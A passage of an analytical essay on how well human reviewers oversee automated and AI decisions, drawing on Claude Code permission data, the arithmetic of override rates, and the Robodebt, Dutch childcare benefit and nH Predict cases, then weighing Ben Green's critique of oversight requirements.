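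| Automatic classifier | 937 (89%) |

The testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Hightower (2026), writing for engineers, cites the same totals and complains that most teams have not adapted the rest of their safeguards to the change.

Anthropic sells the product and wants people to let it run for longer, so an independent test would be valuable. The 89 per cent also covers only one of the two error rates, and a classifier that blocked every command would score 100 per cent on that measure but be useless. Anthropic says that the automatic mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Even with these caveats, the human result is poor, and the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

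The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and they are easier to judge because they describe the whole task in ordinary language. Users may have rejected some plans because they wanted something else, not because the plans were dangerous, but the high rejection rate suggests that they were reading them.

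Experienced users approve fewer individual steps. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this share grew with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, though The Decoder stresses that the increase is small. These users have moved from approving steps to monitoring the agent, which may be sensible for someone who watches closely but does not protect against a harmful command that runs in a fraction of a second.

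Errors can get through even when the reviewer is attentive, because a careful answer helps little if the software does not apply it to the right action. Khan tested agent frameworks and found gaps in their approval steps.

### Why a low override rate proves little

People who approve 97 per cent of requests are not necessarily careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous and users had no other reason to refuse, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. The testers' results are stronger evidence that reviewers miss errors, because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous.

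An override rate combines three unknown quantities: how often the system is wrong, how many of those errors the reviewer catches and how many correct outputs she overturns. Very different offices can therefore report the same figure. Both of these reviewers check 10,000 outputs:

| | Good system, attentive reviewer | Poor system, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 1,000 |
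| Wrong outputs she overturns | 90 | 50 |
| Correct outputs she overturns | 10 | 50 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors after review | 20 | 1,000 |

The second reviewer corrects 50 outputs and spoils 50, so the office would have as many errors without her.

A high override rate is no more reliable than a low one as a sign that reviewers catch errors. After the SCHUFA ruling, an office whose officers confirm almost every hold has a legal reason to worry about its low override rate. It could raise that rate by having officers release some holds at random, but this would make its decisions worse.

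To tell the two reviewers apart, the office needs to know the right answer in at least some cases. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that for many decisions nobody can say what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, which makes over-reliance hard to prove in court. An inquiry may establish whether a claimant had hidden income, but a company that rejects an applicant usually cannot find out whether she would have been a good employee.

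Where right answers exist, a random sample of decisions can be rechecked without the score, but this takes a lot of work if errors are rare. In the first example, the officer accepted 9,325 scores and missed 300 errors, so a sample of 100 accepted scores would contain about three missed errors. Planting errors takes less work. If she catches 40 out of 100 planted errors, the true rate at which she catches errors is probably between 30 and 50 per cent. If she catches 10 out of 25, the range is about 20 to 60 per cent.

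### Remedies

The AI Act relies partly on making overseers aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that Article 14 gives this duty to the provider, when the bias occurs at the deployer and depends on motivation, workload and organisation as well as design. They want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Knowing about a bias may also change little, as the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests.

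#### Explanations

The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more with AI when it gave an explanation. That comparison does not show that the explanations caused the greater improvement, because the experiments that included them may have differed from the others in other ways.

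EDPS lists the idea that transparency improves oversight among the assumptions it considers mistaken. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with recommendations from a system. The clinicians chose less accurately when the system recommended the wrong drug and gave a simple, limited explanation. The paper also cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and participants stood to gain from being right.

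An explanation is most likely to help if it makes an error easier to find. "Main factor: a deposit of €1,900 on 27 February; payslip on file" directs the officer to a document that could prove the score wrong, whereas "High financial irregularity" gives her nothing to check. The first study by Recchia and colleagues suggests also showing the best case for releasing the payment next to the case for holding it.

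#### Deciding before seeing the output

An officer who records her own view before she sees the score cannot simply copy it. EDPS recommends that auditors consider this order for non-urgent tasks, and describes radiology workflows that encourage it. The office can also see how often the score changes her mind and whether the change improves her decision.

Reviewers who record their own estimate before seeing the system's answer can still be swayed by its errors. In both studies by Recchia and colleagues, participants did this and still moved towards the model's answer when it was wrong. Most of them knew little about the subject, so they had little reason to trust their first estimate. An experienced benefits officer might keep to hers more often. Estimating first would also take her longer, because she could no longer use the score to decide where to look.

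#### Planted errors and feedback

Airport security software occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into a real X-ray scan, then tells staff whether they spotted it. EDPS recommends the method, called threat image projection, because people who rarely see an error stop expecting one. It gives no figures for how much the method improves detection. The benefits office could insert invented claims with a wrong score and an innocent explanation in the file, provided that its payment software recognised them and took no action. The office would have to vary the claims, or officers would learn to recognise them.

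Planted errors also give reviewers feedback on whether their decisions were right, which the professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre said they lacked. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the Centre's study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A single course is unlikely to replace regular feedback. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that short training packages brought only modest improvements in the trial with 522 peer reviewers.

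#### Fewer cases

In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in computer science and psychology had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that used their judgment, such as concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answers the system tended to get wrong. The workshops did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

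The decline over a session with Claude Code is better evidence that volume matters. But extra time does not help a reviewer who has no good way to check, as the freelancers' 16 hours of research showed. The benefits office would gain most by both cutting the caseload and improving the file. Limiting review to the 500 holds would cut the caseload, and those cases contain a higher share of errors than the rest.

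#### Freedom to disagree

Reviewers who spot an error can correct it only if they are allowed to override the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change a person's category. But according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

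This evidence comes from cases and interviews rather than trials, so it does not show how many more errors advisers would have caught with their managers' support. The office can at least avoid making agreement the easier choice. If its software requires a written reason only when an officer rejects a score, a tired officer will accept the score. Requiring a reason for a random sample of accepted scores too would reduce the difference in effort.

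#### A second reviewer

Adding a second officer can help or harm, depending on how the office combines their views. Take two officers with the rates from the first example, who judge all 10,000 scores independently:

| Rule | Errors caught, of 500 | Correct scores spoiled, of 9,500 | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 200 | 475 | 775 |
| Either officer can overturn | 320 | 926 | 1,106 |
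| Both must agree to overturn | 80 | 24 | 444 |

Only the last rule results in fewer errors than the 500 made without review, and it does so by making overrides rare. Because it also leaves 420 wrong scores in place, it would suit an office that mainly wants to stop officers from overriding correct scores, but not one that wants to help honest claimants who were scored wrongly.

These figures depend on the reviewers being independent. To preserve that independence, EDPS suggests that two reviewers can work in parallel without seeing each other's decision. Replacing the second officer with another AI system would not guarantee independence either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes.

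#### Different work for the person and the system

In most of the experiments, the person and the AI answered the same question, and then the person chose. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when each had a separate part of the task. This finding is exploratory, and the 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few for a firm result.

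It fits the other evidence, though. Reviewers did well with the bird photographs because they were good at the task themselves, and participants in the earlier chatbot experiment did well because they had information that the model lacked. The benefits officer is unlikely to beat the software at finding patterns in 10,000 bank statements, but she can telephone the claimant and ask where the €1,900 came from.

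## Cases where the safeguards failed together, and the charge that they shift blame

In 2015, Australia's welfare agency largely removed from its debt inquiries the work officers did to check a case, such as phoning a claimant about a strange deposit. The resulting scheme, Robodebt, raised debts by formula and left people to disprove them. At the Dutch tax authority, officials reviewed risky childcare benefit claims but could not see why a claim counted as risky. In the United States, patients allege that a large insurer let software end their care, which the insurer denies. For each case we can ask what people recorded and who read it, who could stop the arrangement, and who decided.

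### Robodebt

Robodebt used simple automation rather than AI. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, traced it to a proposal by the Department of Human Services to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held figures for their annual pay. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* describes the rule that connected the two:

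assumed income per fortnight = income for the year ÷ 26

If the result was higher than the income a person had reported, the system raised a debt.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July and December, then stops work and claims benefit from January to June. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The formula spreads her pay over the whole year, so it assumes she earned A$1,000 in each of them. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 a fortnight, she would appear to have been overpaid A$450 each fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, although she owes nothing. The formula works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

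Before the scheme, officers who found a mismatch usually asked the employer for payslips, and they handled about 20,000 cases a year. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the payslips themselves, some of them years old, and the system used the average if they did not. By Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The two counts of people may differ because some who received a notice never had an unlawful debt.

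There were many written warnings. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal to cabinet left this advice out. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases. These first-level rulings were private, and each covered one person's debt. The department did not appeal them, so it avoided a public ruling that might have ended the practice. The Commission found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. According to Coade (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's weak legal basis.

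Ministers and department heads could have stopped the scheme at any time. They stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before the government conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was unlawful. People had chosen the formula and kept it, though no officer had decided most of the individual cases. The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage the prime minister quoted when he received the report (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

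### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 its benefits office used a risk classification model to choose which applications to check. The model learned from earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and gave each new one a score between 0 and 1. An official manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores.

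Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official did not learn what had raised the score. If she had known, she could have asked for a missing invoice or objected to the use of the parent's nationality. She knew only that the system had rated the family as risky, which gave her a reason for suspicion but nothing specific to check.

In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used applicants' citizenship status (Dutch or not) as a risk indicator, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had also kept data on the dual nationality of about 1.4 million people that it should have deleted years earlier. It was fined €2.75 million in 2021.

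The model selected which parents officials looked at, but a separate rule made the consequences ruinous. If a parent could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the office reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all €10,000. Officials and courts treated this as a legal requirement until the country's highest administrative court changed its interpretation in October 2019.

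Some of the worst treatment did not depend on the model. A team of fraud investigators suspected certain childcare agencies and stopped benefits for all the agencies' customers. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that the authority had acted wrongly in one such case and should compensate the parents. Her managers set the advice aside, and parliament did not see it until 2020.

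In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned a month later. By then the scandal had affected tens of thousands of families. Showing officials the reasons for each score would have helped them find innocent parents sooner, but parents who had made small mistakes would still have faced the same repayment rule.

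### nH Predict

In the United States, more than 31 million older and disabled people have Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. Many of these insurers have used naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth since 2020, to manage care after a hospital stay. Its tool nH Predict estimates the length of a patient's nursing home stay by comparing the patient with six million others in a database.

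Ross and Herman (2023), writing in STAT, describe an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder, for whom the tool predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth customer, stopped paying on the 17th day, although her notes showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed thousands of dollars.

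The reporters later obtained evidence that naviHealth wanted case managers to keep stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days, and then within 1 per cent, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, which reproduces the reporters' own account, adds that employees who strayed from the predictions risked dismissal. For a prediction of 16.6 days, 3 per cent is about 12 hours and 1 per cent about four. The 1 per cent target applied to patients overall, so a stay that ran five days over could offset one that ended five days early, but it still gave staff a reason to treat every extra day as a problem.

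The companies reject this account. naviHealth told the reporters that the tool is a guide for planning care and "is not used to make coverage determinations". The insurer UnitedHealthcare insists in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) that only medical directors make those decisions, using Medicare's criteria. The dispute is about whether the doctors used their own judgment, since a doctor may well have signed every denial. The reporters found that the doctors deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time.

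#### The 90 per cent error rate

The plaintiffs allege that the tool has an error rate of 90 per cent. They derive the figure from the share of appealed denials that were later reversed, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. People probably appeal the denials that look most clearly wrong, so the figure is weak evidence of the error rate among the rest.

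Federal inspectors found a similar pattern in requests for admission to nursing facilities. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined decisions by 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and their care providers appealed 18 per cent of denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17 per cent of all denials were wrong, and nobody knows how many of the unappealed denials were. For denials that naviHealth had issued, the reversal rate was 97 per cent. The inspectors did not examine nH Predict, and admission is a different decision from ending a stay, but the figures suggest that the first reviews were poor.

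#### The state of the litigation

The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was a 91-year-old man with a broken leg and ankle. According to Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, his family says he paid about $150,000 for care after the insurer stopped covering it.

In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare had told members in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The remaining claims depend on whether the company kept that promise.

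The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on:

- how nH Predict works, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions;
- how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care;
- what its internal AI Review Board knew about the tool;
- what savings it expected when it bought naviHealth.

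The company does not have to disclose the source code, data or rules. The plaintiffs may therefore learn a good deal about how people used the predictions but much less about how the tool produced them. The court also cited a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the plaintiffs' theory but does not prove that the tool caused the rise.

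No court has ruled on whether the software made the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to represent all affected members, with the case expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Both dates may have moved, because the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September extended one deadline and told the parties to propose new dates for the others. It also let the insurer add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally keeps courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The insurer wants to use this defence against the argument in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for a review process they never got.

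### How the safeguards depend on one another

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | nH Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people recorded, and who read it | Legal warnings and tribunal rulings, which officials read and did not act on | Scores without reasons; a lawyer's warning that managers set aside | Predicted and actual stays, which managers allegedly used to judge staff |
| Who could stop it | Ministers and department heads | Managers and ministers; parliament could change the law | The insurer; a patient could contest only her own denial |
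| Who decided | Software, by a rule that officials had chosen | Officials who did not know the reasons for the score | Doctors, according to the insurer; in practice the software, according to the plaintiffs |

Tribunal members in Australia had good evidence and used it, but they could cancel only the debt in front of them. The Australian cabinet had the power to end the problem that their rulings documented, but it had less reason to do so because the proposal it approved did not contain the legal warning. In the nursing home case, if departing from the prediction put the doctor's job at risk, her decision gave patients little protection, and her signature would show only that she had complied.

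A rough calculation shows why it rarely helps to improve one safeguard alone. Suppose again that 150 of the benefits office's 500 proposed holds are wrong, and that the file contains evidence of the mistake in 80 per cent of those cases. Officers have time to open half of the files, and managers let them act on half of what they find:

wrong holds prevented = 150 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 30

If the office perfected its records, officers would prevent about 38. If it kept the same records but let officers act on everything they found, they would prevent 60. If managers forbade overrides, officers would prevent none, however good the records were. Weak authority probably does more harm than the formula implies, because officers who cannot act on what they find will stop opening files.

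One safeguard can damage another. A record of how often reviewers depart from a system's predictions can reveal those who approve everything, but it can also identify those who disagree. If the allegations about naviHealth are true, managers used such a record to push staff towards the predictions. An office that logs overrides should therefore decide in advance who may see individual reviewers' figures and for what purpose.

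The search logs of Flock Safety's cameras had a better effect because city councils learned from them how outsiders had used the cities' data and could then cancel the contract.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green thinks that requirements for human oversight cause harm themselves. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare.

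| What the document does | Number | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts "solely" automated decisions | 20 | An agency can escape by adding a person who approves everything |
| Stresses that people keep their discretion | 14 | People often override the algorithm when it is right |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | None defines it, and the usual ingredients do not improve decisions or are very hard to achieve |

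His argument runs as follows:

1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. People cannot reliably find and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
3. The condition therefore leaves most of the harm in place.
4. It also reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt systems that they should have rejected.
5. When something goes wrong, agency leaders and suppliers can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

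Green adds that better oversight would not make every system acceptable. If face recognition in policing is unjust in itself, an officer who catches all its errors only makes it harder to oppose. This part of the argument persuades only those who already object to the use, because someone who considers face recognition acceptable when it is accurate would welcome such an officer.

#### Whether people can do what the rules demand

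Experiments on reviewers mostly support Green here, although people who know a task well can improve on the software. His own examples from practice are also mixed. Police in London judged computer-generated face matches to be correct about three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. But staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

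Robodebt is a difficult case for the strongest version of this premise. The officers who had asked employers for payslips could find out what someone had earned in each fortnight, and errors multiplied when the department removed that step. Green could answer that the officers were not overseeing an algorithm at all, because he defines human oversight as judgment when the algorithm produces a particular output, and these officers gathered their own evidence. That answer would preserve his premise but limit it to people who approve or reject a score, excluding those who investigate a case.

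He would also say that nobody should have tried to fix averaging by adding human checks, because the rule was unlawful and unreliable. I agree, since an officer who had the payslips did not need the average.

The premise is most convincing as a rule about the burden of proof. Green wants regulators to assume that oversight will fail unless an agency shows otherwise, and regulators can adopt that rule without believing that people always fail.

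#### Whether oversight makes bad systems acceptable

Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the tool's errors and biases but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing, as long as they used their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, since a score can't improve sentencing if it isn't allowed to change any sentence.

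The contradiction is less complete than he suggests. A score can shift a judge's view in some cases without determining the result in any, just as a witness's testimony can. But the court relied on judges' discretion even though it had no evidence that they could give the score the right weight. Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion".

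These examples show officials using human oversight to defend a system, but not that they would have dropped the system if they had lacked that defence. The Australian government launched Robodebt with hardly any human review to cite, so a bad system can go ahead without it. To establish that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad systems, researchers would have to compare similar agencies with and without such rules, which Green's survey of documents does not do.

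A requirement for human decisions can also make a system easier to challenge in court. Uber's drivers won in Amsterdam because the company could not prove that its staff had really reviewed their cases. In Minnesota, the plaintiffs' claims survived because the insurer had promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians. Without that promise, they might have had no case. The promise may have reassured members when they bought insurance, as Green would expect, but because of it the company must now produce documents about how its doctors worked.

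#### Whether blame falls on front-line staff

Green's example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false face match. The police chief and representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, whose work the chief called "sloppy". The detective and the commanding officer were disciplined. But the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that he and the suppliers bore more of the responsibility because they had chosen to use it.

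Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it. The operator has little control over how the system behaves but is the easiest person to hold responsible.

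Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but it appeared closed to the operators because a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They misread the situation and reduced the flow of cooling water. Another case is the Air France plane that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. Because of automation, the pilots had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude. They reacted wrongly, and all 228 people on board died.

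The operators in both cases did make mistakes, and better design would not excuse every mistake. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Her inattention was a cause of the death, but a fair account would also mention that the company had reduced the crew from two people to one and that its software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

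Elish's cases illustrate how blame can move to operators, but she chose them for that purpose, so they cannot show how often it happens. The larger cases here are mixed:

- Australia's Royal Commission held ministers and senior officials responsible. Before that, the burden had fallen on benefit recipients, who had to disprove their debts.
- The Dutch committee criticised institutions, and the whole cabinet resigned.
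- The patients in Minnesota are suing companies rather than case managers, though the insurer's defence stresses that its medical directors made the decisions.
- Horizon's sub-postmasters fit Elish's account most closely, since they operated the system at the counter and went to prison for some of its errors.

Public inquiries probably make it harder to blame junior staff, because investigators can demand documents from senior staff. But most wrong decisions never lead to an inquiry, so an organisation's own managers decide who was at fault.

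The benefits office could use planted errors to make that judgment fairer. If nine out of ten officers miss the same error under normal working conditions, managers have designed a job that people cannot do, and they should answer for it. Managers have better grounds for asking an officer what happened when the other nine caught the error. Green similarly would adjust operators' responsibility to what the agency could reasonably expect of them, without exempting them entirely.

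### Justifying a system before adopting it

Green proposes that agencies be required to get approval before they use an algorithm for serious decisions. An agency would first write a report that explains why the algorithm is suitable and gives evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or an elected body would then review the report and decide whether to approve the algorithm's use.

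The report would begin with uses that are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. For the remaining uses, Green asks how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy tests show the algorithm to be. He would mostly automate decisions that need little judgment if the algorithm is reliable, and leave decisions that need a lot of judgment to people if it is not. In the mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if research showed that it helped. The benefits office might therefore automate calculating an allowance from verified income, but it would need evidence before letting a score influence the judgment of whether a deposit looks like fraud.

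The evidence would come from experiments with ordinary people and then with the staff who would use the tool. The benefits office could run a trial on old claims whose right answers it knows. Suppose its officers decide 300 claims without the score and 300 similar ones with it, and their share of wrong decisions falls from 30 to 20 per cent. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, and the true improvement would probably be between 3 and 17 percentage points. At 19 minutes per case, the trial would take about 190 hours, or five weeks of one officer's time, which is little time to spend testing a system that stops 500 payments a month. But officers may read files more carefully in a trial than they do a year later, so Green also wants agencies to monitor how staff use the tool after its launch.

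Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example of public approval. City departments there must publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the council's consent before using it. State and federal agencies could adapt the existing procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and explains how it responded.

The proposal would probably have exposed the flaw in Robodebt's formula. A test on a few hundred people whose payslips were available would have shown how often the average was wrong. But the officials who withheld legal advice from cabinet might also have written a misleading report. An agency's evidence is much more credible if outsiders can examine the data and the rules. The Royal Commission recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Services Australia, which now runs the benefits system, says the government accepted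 all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

Public approval is a weaker protection for unpopular groups. The Australian government announced Robodebt's savings in its budget, and the Dutch parliament had supported a hard line on benefit fraud. A majority may approve a system because it expects the mistakes to harm other people. Green's list of unacceptable uses is meant to prevent some of this, but the same majority may refuse to agree to it.

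Prior approval also delays good systems. If an algorithm would let judges release more defendants safely, each month of review keeps some people in jail. Agencies could shorten the process for low-risk uses, which Green allows by limiting it to serious decisions. His proposal is for governments, so it doesn't cover private insurers such as UnitedHealthcare. Medicare could impose a similar condition on them because it pays for the plans. This would have been useful for nH Predict, because in 2023 Ross and Herman found no published study of how well it worked in practice.

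Green explains in detail how an agency should get permission to use an algorithm, but says much less about how it should lose that permission. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and by then the department had included the money from it in its budget. If approval lapsed after two years unless the agency produced new evidence, officials who wanted to keep a scheme would have to defend it again, and opponents would not have to wait for a court case or a scandal to end it.
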